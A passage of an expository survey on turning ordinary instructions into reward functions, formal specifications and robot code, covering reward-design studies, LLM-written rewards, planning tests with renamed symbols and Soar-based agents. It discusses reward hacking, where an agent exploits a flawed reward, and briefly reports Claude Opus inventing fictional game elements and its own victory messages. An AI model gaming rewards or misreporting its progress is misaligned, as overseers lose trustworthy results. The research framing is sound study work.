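The task is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for it to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The experts chose a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and had an hour to train agents and adjust their choices.

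Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 still did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had written a reward function that failed to encode the task. One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35), and both (−1). With this reward function, the best strategy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 on most steps and a long walk to the food risks thirst.

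The same mistake produces the robot that never puts the cup down. Most of the experts (83%) described ranking situations by how good they are, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They could have avoided the problem by giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could handle that reward, but 97% of the experts added shaping rewards.

The experts also tuned their rewards to one learning algorithm without realising it. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a function that did far better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, DDQN, one expert's discarded function led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over a training run, while the submitted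 one led to about 1,000.

In a larger experiment without human participants, the team ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple learner did with them. When they changed only the learner's discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a correlation of 0.07). A good result on the task metric therefore depends on both the reward function and the learner, and the same function may fail with a different learner.

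This is one tiny game, and real tasks might be easier or harder to specify. But half of the experts got four numbers wrong even though they knew the true metric, had no ambiguous English to interpret, and used no language model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Reward functions that look like natural simplifications of the true one often allow reward hacking, in which an agent scores higher on the simple version and lower on the true one.

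### Several translations and a vote

When two people translate an instruction separately, one may include a step that the other forgot. A second translation is useful to the extent that the translators make different mistakes. Richter and Papadakis found that ten programs from one language model often share a misreading of the instruction. A test written by that model may share it too.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, relied on such tests. Their method, LEARN-Opt, follows Eureka's loop, except that the language model also writes the metric, which people supplied for Eureka. The model uses a description of the system and a one-sentence goal to plan how to measure success, then writes code that computes the measurement and code that ranks the policies. It does this three times to produce three separate analysers,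 which choose the best policy by majority vote.

The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times on each of five simulated tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. They scored the final policies with their own metrics. The table gives the average over the ten runs, on random seeds that the search hadn't used.

| Task and measure | Simulator's original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metrics |
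|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Hover a drone: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged runner: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid runner: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Open a cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

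On average, LEARN-Opt did worse than the original reward on every task. Human metrics helped a lot on the drone and the four-legged runner but made little difference on the humanoid and the cabinet. The best of the ten runs beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, though some of the margins were small. But the researchers identified that run with their own metrics, so someone without a metric couldn't have picked it out this way.

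LEARN-Opt also received more help with the meaning of its goals than the label "fully autonomous" suggests. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted the system descriptions from existing documentation. The description for the pole explains that upright means a pole angle of zero, which is exactly what the researchers' metric measures, so a model could copy its criterion from the description and have little left to translate. The other goals, such as running forward as fast as possible, are also close to being measurements, unlike "somewhere safer".

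The researchers compared the analysers' choices with those of the human metrics on 150 sets of results. A vote among three analysers matched the metrics more often than a single analyser did, but adding more analysers brought no significant improvement. If each analyser were right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. The lack of significant improvement beyond three therefore suggests that the analysers shared mistakes, though the experiment may have been too small to detect further gains. Translations from different models, or from a model and a person, would probably share fewer mistakes.

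### Tests that come too early

A program can pass in simulation and still fail on a real robot arm, as ASPIRE's programs did. A simulator can test only what its builders put into it. If a simulated cup contains no liquid, for example, a program that tips it sideways will pass.

Testing a reward function at the wrong stage of training can give misleading results, even with a good simulator and a good metric. Suppose one function rewards the robot for getting close to a cup, and another rewards it only for setting the cup down safely. The first will look better while the robot can't yet grasp anything, but later it may be useless or harmful.

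*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate rewards at several points in training. Each time, it makes identical copies of the current learner, trains each copy briefly under a different reward, and compares the copies on a shared task metric. If no reward is clearly best, it keeps the current one. If one reward is best early and another is reliably best later, it trains with the first and then switches to the second.

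On a simulated task in which an arm opens a cabinet, the comparisons were unreliable while the learner was weak and became informative later. Training only on the reward closest to the real task gave a peak success score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.022, averaged over eight runs. Starting with an easier reward and switching after a short warm-up gave a peak of 0.389 and a final score of 0.163. The comparisons took extra training time. When the single-reward learner was given the same extra time, its peak rose to 0.339, but its final score was still 0.019.

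Results varied a lot between runs, and the best schedule differed between two sets of rewards written by a language model. The procedure also could not rank the methods on two tasks, because every method reached the maximum on ball balancing and none learned to stack cubes.

Wu and colleagues treat generated rewards as hypotheses, which seems right. But their tests need an agreed metric, so they can only show more reliably which reward meets it. If the metric were `task_done`, the procedure would select a reward for moving cups without regard to the tea.

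### Judging by watching

Watching avoids step 1 of the argument, because the observer doesn't need a written criterion. A speaker who sees tea on the laptop knows at once that something went wrong. Most people can do this, but few can write or check a formula.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such judgments to find a formula. Their program starts with a large set of candidate formulas and a few examples that the person has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It then looks for a sequence of events that one remaining candidate accepts and another rejects, and asks the person to label it. Either answer eliminates at least one candidate.

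In one example, a delivery robot should follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The program also had a simpler candidate formula, which required only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup. To tell the two apart, the program had the user judge a case in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The user rejected it, which ruled out the simpler formula.

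With a simulated user, the program found the right formula for all 36 targets when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial examples, it needed about six questions on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. A simulated user never misjudges an example or gets tired, so real people would probably do worse. They would still have an easier job than the participants in the capture-the-flag study, because the program works out which cases matter and the person only judges them.

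The program can generate questions only about distinctions its vocabulary can express. If the vocabulary has no term for "full", no candidate formula can distinguish tilting a cup full of tea from tilting an empty one. If the person accepted one and rejected the other, no formula could fit both answers, and the contradiction would reveal that something was missing. But the person would have to see the robot tilt both cups, and the program has no basis for requesting that comparison.

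Watching can also test a reward function before any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures whether a reward function ranks behaviours in the same order as a person. If there are no ties, the formula is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs,

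so 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

The earlier reward code for the cup gave 0.05 for every step the robot held the cup away from the edge and 1 for setting it down. The robot starts with the cup in its hand, away from the edge. The table shows each behaviour's total reward with and without the 0.05 holding reward, using a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

| Behaviour | Speaker's ranking | Reward with the bonus | Reward without it |
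|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup down at once | best | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hold the cup forever | middle | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Spend 20 steps emptying it over the laptop, then put it down | worst | 1.73 | 0.82 |

With the bonus, the code matches the speaker's ranking on only one of the three pairs, in which holding the cup is better than emptying it over the laptop. The coefficient is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33, which gives a clear warning without any training. Without the bonus, the code matches the speaker on two pairs and the coefficient rises to 0.33. The remaining mismatch is about the spill. Replacing the bonus with shaping that cancels out would also give 0.33, because such shaping never changes how behaviours with the same starting point rank against each other.

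But if nobody had thought to include the spill, the only pair left would be putting the cup down and holding it forever, and the code without the bonus would score a perfect 1. The coefficient depends on which behaviours the person ranked, and choosing them takes the same foresight as writing a good test. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, which they generated by partly training agents on different reward functions. That might produce a spill by accident, if the simulator includes liquid.

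The evidence that the coefficient helps comes from two small studies. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water game. They picked the better one 65% of the time from the functions alone and 93% of the time when they could also see the coefficients. The rankings came from the game's true metric instead of an expert, so they were perfectly consistent, and the study didn't count the time an expert would need to produce them.

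Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real judgments in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander and chose the better landing in each. Another 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match these preferences. Six of them saw the coefficient, and landers trained with their weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, so the team also developed a method that learns the reward directly from the preferences.

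People can also judge only the situations that come up. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose designer rewards it according to the terrain it crosses but did not think about lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector gives meaningless readings, the reward becomes arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. Watching it on grass and dirt would not have revealed the problem. As Booth and colleagues describe it, the paper treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as a complete definition. A household robot could treat `task_done` the same way and be careful when it meets something the test's writer probably never considered, such as a laptop.

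Watching the robot therefore seems the strongest of the three replies for mistakes that show in ordinary use, but it is weak for rare conditions and for anything too dangerous to try. By contrast, a short criterion such as `G (full -> level)` applies to every cup the robot will ever move, including ones nobody has watched it move, but only if somebody thought to write it.

### What a reviewer can trace

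When a check fails or the robot does the wrong thing, someone will want to find the step where the code departed from the instruction. This was easier with the symbolic systems. Mostow's BAR, like FOO before it, reached its procedure through a chain of named transformations that a reader could follow one at a time. Some of them were heuristic, and a reader could find where a rule of thumb such as "play low" replaced the advice. But the chain began with a formal clause that a person had translated from English without recording how.

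A language model translates English into code without such a chain. It produces the code and, if asked, an explanation of it. The explanation may be accurate, and it can be useful as a list of assumptions to accept or reject. But the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model arrived at the code. Logs of a robot's primitive calls are more dependable, but they record only what the robot did, not why the model chose it.

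Cosler and colleagues' tool offers a partial substitute by pairing phrases from the sentence with pieces of the formula. A user can check each pair against the sentence, including the step from English that BAR didn't cover. The model still writes the final formula, so the formula can be wrong even when every pair is correct.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) breaks the translation into a set of questions, each with a fixed list of possible answers. A small classifier picks the answers, which determine the formula. The method is meant to let a robot translate instructions without a large model or a network connection, but the answers would also give a reviewer a list of decisions to check, much like BAR's steps.

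Most policy code and reward code has nothing like this. In the cup program, a reviewer finds `> 0.15`, perhaps with a comment such as "keep a safe distance from the edge". BAR would have needed a person to write a rule that turns "safe" into a distance, and the reviewer could have disputed the rule. Here the reviewer can ask the model why it chose 15 centimetres and will get a sensible answer, but the model would probably have given an equally sensible answer for 10 or 30.

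## Whether world knowledge closes the gap

A language model can give a sensible reason for 15 centimetres because its training text covers cups, tables and accidents at length. FOO had no such source, and it worked only with definitions that people had typed in. An optimist can argue from this difference that the old problem has largely gone:

1. Symbolic programs couldn't follow ordinary advice mainly because they lacked knowledge.
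2. Language models have that knowledge.
3. It gets into the code they write.
4. It is right for the robot, the scene and the person at hand.

The argument depends on all four. A model that can explain why tea runs out of a tilted cup will still write a program that spills it if the model leaves that fact out of the program, or if the program can't detect that the cup is full.

### What held the symbolic programs back

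Knowledge was certainly scarce, but other things were missing too.

One was ordinary English. The line of work that began with Instructo-Soar led to Rosie, a program that learns games and robot tasks from typed instructions. *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) reprints a session in which a person tries to teach Rosie tic-tac-toe and the program responds with "What are the verb and parameter arguments associated with this action?" Few people could answer that. Lawley and MacLellan write that such systems worked only for people in the laboratory who knew their peculiar syntax, and that designers often had to list synonyms by hand. A language model removes this obstacle even if it contributes no facts about the world.

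Perception and movement, which Instructo-Soar's simulator handled, were another part of the gap. On a physical robot, facts about cups don't locate a cup or close a gripper around it. Human-made primitives do much of this work, and the models in CaP-X did worse as Fu and colleagues removed those primitives.

Neither obstacle applies in Hearts, where a player sees the cards perfectly and people had already put the advice into LISP. The learning program still had to play many games to find out which piece of advice matters when, because no definition specifies this.

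Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested in 1969 that translating a problem out of natural language might be a substantial part of solving it. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) quote the passage in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* and add that a person still generally does the translating. Missing knowledge was probably still the largest obstacle in a kitchen, but even if a model supplied all of it, the robot might still be unable to find the cup.

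### Blocksworld with the names removed

It is hard to tell whether a model has a piece of knowledge or has worked out the answer from the prompt. Planning researchers separate the two by changing names. Their usual example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. The problem states every rule. In simplified notation, one of the actions looks like this:

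```
pick_up(x)   needs:    clear(x), on_table(x), hand_empty
             adds:     holding(x)
             removes:  clear(x), on_table(x), hand_empty
```

Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the meaning taken out of the names:

```
qv7k(x)      needs:    b2rm(x), x9ft(x), zp4
             adds:     h3wd(x)
             removes:  b2rm(x), x9ft(x), zp4
```

A classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions, does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the words' meanings. If a language model does worse on the second version, those meanings were helping it on the first.

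Early language models relied on familiar names for nearly all their success at planning. Only a few years ago, models couldn't reliably solve simple planning problems, and some couldn't solve any with the names removed. Critics concluded that the models were matching familiar text and could not plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) measured this dependence in an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens, which left every solution unchanged. The model produced a valid plan 67.5% of the time with all names intact, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. It never declined to answer, but as more names were replaced, it produced more actions that were malformed or broke the rules. The sample is small, and the uncertainty ranges for the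 first and last figures overlap slightly.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test on newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight families, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the formal rules, two solved examples from other families and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. A separate program checked every plan.

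| System | All 360, real names | All 360, random names | 45 Blocksworld, real names | 45 Blocksworld, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

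When the names were replaced with random ones, GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still came within three problems of Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, but it produced far more reasoning text on the renamed problems than on the originals.

The model might have recognised the disguised puzzles from its training data. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it often identified four of the eight families, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But its total fell by seven problems across those four families and by seven across the four it never identified, so recognition doesn't explain how well it did.

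The old conclusion that language models can't plan no longer holds, but the implications for world knowledge are less clear. A drop in score after renaming is evidence that the model has useful associations with words like "stack" and "clear", so it doesn't weaken the optimistic view. The small drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a strong model can also reason from rules it hasn't seen before. But a planning problem includes every relevant rule, while an instruction like "Move the cup somewhere safer" includes almost none. These scores therefore measure how well a model uses the information it is given, and provide little evidence of how much it can supply itself.

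### From the model to the program

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to turn it into working code. The clearest case involves Soar, the system on which Huffman and Laird built Instructo-Soar. Soar agents run on if-then rules written in Soar's own notation. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write such rules for the water-jug puzzle, which involves measuring an exact amount with unmarked jugs. To get one litre using a three-litre and a five-litre jug, for example, you fill the small jug and pour it into the large one, then refill the small jug and top up the large one, which leaves one litre in the small jug. The puzzle appears in many books, so a language model has almost certainly seen it often.

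Given only a description in English, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen-Max wrote a working set of Soar rules for any of 100 versions. With one sample set of rules in the prompt, they succeeded on 55% and 66% of the versions, respectively. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failures to the way language models predict text from statistical patterns, which is poorly suited to a strict notation. A simpler explanation is that very little Soar code exists for models to learn from, and they would probably not have had this trouble with Python.

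NL2GenSym looks up relevant passages from Soar's manuals and example programs, has a model write rules, and runs them in Soar. A second model call reviews the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the best rules so far go into the next prompt. The success rate rose to 86% with a Gemini model smaller than the one that had reached 55%, and to 91% with Qwen. Removing the review step lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points, and removing the reference material lowered it by 17.

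Hand-written rules solved 84%, but they were deliberately basic and gave little guidance about which move to try. They averaged about 27,000 decisions per solved puzzle, while the generated rules averaged about 16 and the shortest solutions average about 8. Yuan and colleagues describe the efficient strategies as new discoveries. But Wray and colleagues record that one of them, avoiding situations already visited, was in Laird and Newell's 1983 specification of the puzzle. The model may have been recalling a standard trick, in which case world knowledge reached the code as the optimist hopes.

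In robot code, models apply world knowledge mostly through names, as when Liang and colleagues' model inferred what `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returned. If the `pick_up` function in the cup program were called `FUNC_3`, and its `keep_upright` option `ARG_2`, nothing in the interface would connect them with tea. Researchers have tested models on ordinary software with the names changed. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaces the names of functions and their inputs with placeholders, and *When Names Disappear* (2025) also gives code false names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. Nobody seems to have published such a test on robot primitives, so the nearest evidence comes from small grid worlds.

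In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write code that predicts how a grid world behaves, including when it gives a reward. The model received a description of the task, ten recorded runs, and a typed list of the objects and actions, but no account of what the actions do. Replacing the class names in that list with generic ones made no detectable difference to the code. But performance fell as the team withheld more of the meaningful information, and they concluded that the method relies heavily on it. Apparently the model could do without some labels as long as others remained.

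Wang and colleagues found something similar with reward code. They removed a text field describing game events from both the prompt and the running program, and repeated the training five times. Success on KeyCorridor was nearly the same with and without the field. The model based its rewards on the agent's position and what it was carrying. With the event text available, the model sometimes wrote rewards that were too specific. The remaining fields still had plain names, such as `carrying`, so the experiment did not test the model without meaningful names.

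Names can also suggest things that are false. *Lomekwi* (2026), which tests whether an agent can discover what a set of tools does, tried made-up tool names such as "mifkand" and "varmkey" to keep the agent from relying on prior knowledge. Claude Opus invented a fantasy game around the names, with a "rune-sphere" and a "wardbane" that didn't exist, and wrote its own victory messages. It still solved 24 of 40 episodes by brute force. A robot's designers could cause the same problem by accident. If they name a function `find_safe_spot` and it only checks for collisions, a model could reasonably assume that it also keeps hot tea away from laptops.

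### STARS, a Soar agent that consults a language model

*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the optimist's argument directly. The researchers started with a Soar agent that learns tasks from a person. When it meets an empty can, for instance, it asks for the goal, and the person replies that the can should be in the recycling bin. The agent then plans how to get it there and remembers the method. The researchers kept the same agent but had it ask a language model for the goal. They could then count how much of the knowledge a symbolic advice taker got from the model was good.

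They call the method STARS, and it works like this:

1. The agent fills in a prompt template with the task, the object and where the object is, plus examples of goals in a form that it can read.
2. It collects many of the model's most probable answers.
3. It tests each answer by simulating internally what would happen if it used it. The agent checks that it can parse the sentence, that it can see everything the sentence mentions, and that it can do what the sentence implies. It can't put the dish rack in a cabinet if the rack isn't something its hand can grab.
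4. If an answer fails, the agent tells the model why, for example "No. Cannot see a cabinet.", and collects a new batch.
5. It gives the answers that passed to GPT-4 as a numbered list and asks for the most reasonable one.
6. If a person is available, the agent asks whether the goal is right before acting. The person can answer yes or no, and states the goal only after rejecting all the suggestions, up to a limit of five.

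A simulated robot with one arm had to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries and clear 12 things off a desk. GPT-3 wrote the suggestions. The table gives the percentage of intended outcomes, such as a mug being in the dishwasher, that the robot achieved.

| Method | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting, no checks | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| More suggestions, no checks | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
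| More suggestions, checks and repair | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| STARS, which adds the choice by GPT-4 | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |
| STARS with a person approving goals | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Collecting more suggestions didn't help until the agent checked them. More than 70% of the kitchen suggestions and 85% of the office suggestions were unusable by this robot, though many were probably sound advice for a person in a different room. Only 13% of the kitchen suggestions were both usable and what the user wanted, but each of the 35 objects had at least one suggestion that met both conditions. GPT-3's suggestions contained the needed knowledge, but the symbolic program had to pick out the ones that applied.

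The perfect scores in the last row mean less than they seem to, because a person who can reject every suggestion and state the goal can always get the agent to the right goal. The reduction in the person's effort is more informative. Getting the kitchen tidied properly took 403 words from the person with simple prompting and 127 with STARS, many of them just "yes". When Kirk and colleagues then told the agent to do each task again, it finished without consulting the person or the model.

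The kitchen failures are the clearest evidence of what a model can't supply. Every goal STARS used there was one that some reasonable user might want. It failed on 22.5% because the researchers had decided that dishes on the table were dirty, and the agent couldn't tell a dirty mug from a clean one. When they added three sentences of context, including one saying that dishes on the table were dirty, the score rose to 92.5%. A better-informed model would have made little difference, since the suggestions were already sensible and the agent needed to see whether the mug was dirty or be told.

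The evidence comes from one simulated robot and 2023 models, and the researchers themselves decided which answers were correct. The agent's old parser also understands only a narrow range of English, which explains part of the high rejection rate. A model that writes Python for a robot doesn't have to phrase its suggestions for such a parser.

### Common sense in the wrong place

STARS rejected advice that didn't fit the robot, but general knowledge can also be wrong for a problem in ways that such a check would miss. Wray and colleagues had GPT-4 write specifications of water-jug puzzles, which people then coded into Soar by hand. In one version, the jugs held two, three and five units, and the goal was to measure four. Filling the two-unit jug twice and emptying it into the five-unit jug each time solves the puzzle. When the team asked GPT-4 to solve it directly, it gave the solution from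 the film *Die Hard with a Vengeance*, which uses only the other two jugs. In another version, one container held four quarts and the other nine gallons. GPT-4 pointed out that four quarts make one gallon, then treated the container as holding four gallons.

The specifications were better than the direct answers because the system had GPT-4 revise its own work to make it precise. Soar could use the specifications to solve the variants. However, GPT-4 also tended to advise against pouring water away, which is common sense but wrong for most interesting versions of the puzzle.

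Lawley and MacLellan drew a stricter conclusion and kept the model's knowledge of tasks out of their system. VAL (Verbal Apprentice Learner) uses GPT only to interpret language. GPT splits a sentence into steps, matches each step to an action the program already has, and picks the objects involved. If nothing matches, the program asks the user, as Instructo-Soar did. If told to cook an onion, it asks, "How do I cook an onion?" When the team let language models handle the whole task, the models made up steps, such as washing a knife in a game that has no washing. MacLellan told Georgia Tech that VAL does things as the user taught it, instead of in "some generic random way from the internet".

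Twelve people tried to teach VAL to make onion soup in a simple cooking game, starting from two primitives, moving to a place and pressing the space bar. Nine taught it the whole task, two got as far as cooking the soup, and one made no progress. Two of the three incomplete sessions ended in crashes. Participants could phrase things naturally, which Rosie's users couldn't, but all of them had a lot of programming experience, and many found it tedious to confirm each interpretation. One complained that VAL needed everything explained in too much detail. A model that already knew the recipe could spare users some of that explanation.

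### Who does the four jobs now

Language models now do the first of the four jobs that people did for the symbolic programs, writing the advice in a formal language. They do this easily in Python, and they can do it in an obscure notation such as Soar's if they have manuals, a sample and a way to run their attempts. They can also interpret casual English. VAL's users accepted between 81% and 97% of its interpretations, depending on the step and the model.

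Language models supply the facts that FOO's programmers had to type in, and far more. People still supply what is particular to the case, including the primitives and what they return, reference material for unusual software, and facts such as which mugs are dirty. This is much less work than describing a whole kitchen from scratch, but someone has to realise that these details are needed.

The models can also choose among translations quickly, but their choices are only partly reliable. GPT-4's choice raised STARS from 77.8% to 94.4% on the grocery task, but added nothing on the kitchen task until GPT-4 had the context. Choosing well among possible moves can matter just as much. For one water-jug puzzle in Wray and colleagues' tests, a few rules of thumb of the kind GPT-4 had come up with cut Soar's search from over two million decisions to about 15,000. Where the choice depends on taste,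 a model can only guess the most common preference. It also seldom shows the alternatives, whereas BAR let the user pick from its remaining plans.

Software can often establish that a procedure runs and meets a test, as Soar did for Yuan and colleagues' rules. People still have to decide whether the procedure does what the adviser meant, though a model can catch some mistakes. VAL has a check that turns the chosen action back into an English sentence and asks GPT whether it paraphrases the original. Judged by the users' own decisions, the check would have let through only 1% of the wrong matches but also rejected 21% of the right ones. It guards against mistranslation but not against omissions in the instruction itself, such as never mentioning the tea. Models may also be poor at generating the cases that would expose a mistake. Test cases were the weakest part of what GPT-4 produced for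 Wray and colleagues, and it never included two jugs of the same size.

### Will newer models do the rest?

There is a good case that newer models will close the gap. GPT-3 couldn't see the kitchen, so it suggested cabinets that weren't there. Current models take in camera images and can often see that there is no cabinet, or that a mug has coffee in it. Within a few generations, models went from solving no planning problems to solving more than the best classical planners, and they came to rely less on meaningful names. The strongest models also need less help from ready-made primitives than earlier ones did, and the best coding agents can ask good questions when told to. The context that STARS lacked in the kitchen was only three sentences long, and a household robot could ask for it once and store it.

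One argument against this is that more training can't reveal whether the household in the same kitchen example keeps cereal in the cupboard or the pantry, because no text says so. All of STARS's choices in that kitchen were already reasonable, and Kirk and colleagues judged 77.5% close to the best it could do without more context or a person's help. A stronger model would guess the usual arrangement more reliably but would still be wrong in homes that do things differently. Its mistakes might also be harder to notice, since a sensible wrong answer attracts less attention than a cabinet that doesn't exist.

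Progress is also easier to measure on some tasks than on others. Planning problems come with a program that checks the plan, and robot benchmarks come with a simulator that checks whether the robot succeeded. Models have improved quickly on tasks with such tests because developers can train on the tests and everyone can see the scores. No comparable record exists for instructions like the one about the cup, so the rising scores don't show whether models are getting better at handling them, or how quickly.

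Both cases can be right about different facts. Newer models will probably supply nearly all the general or visible facts, which were most of what FOO's programmers had to write, but the speaker will still have to supply the facts that only they know. How much of an ordinary instruction depends on those facts is an empirical question, and STARS is too old and too small to answer it. Repeating the experiment with a current model that can see the room, in real kitchens where the residents decide where the mugs go, would help.
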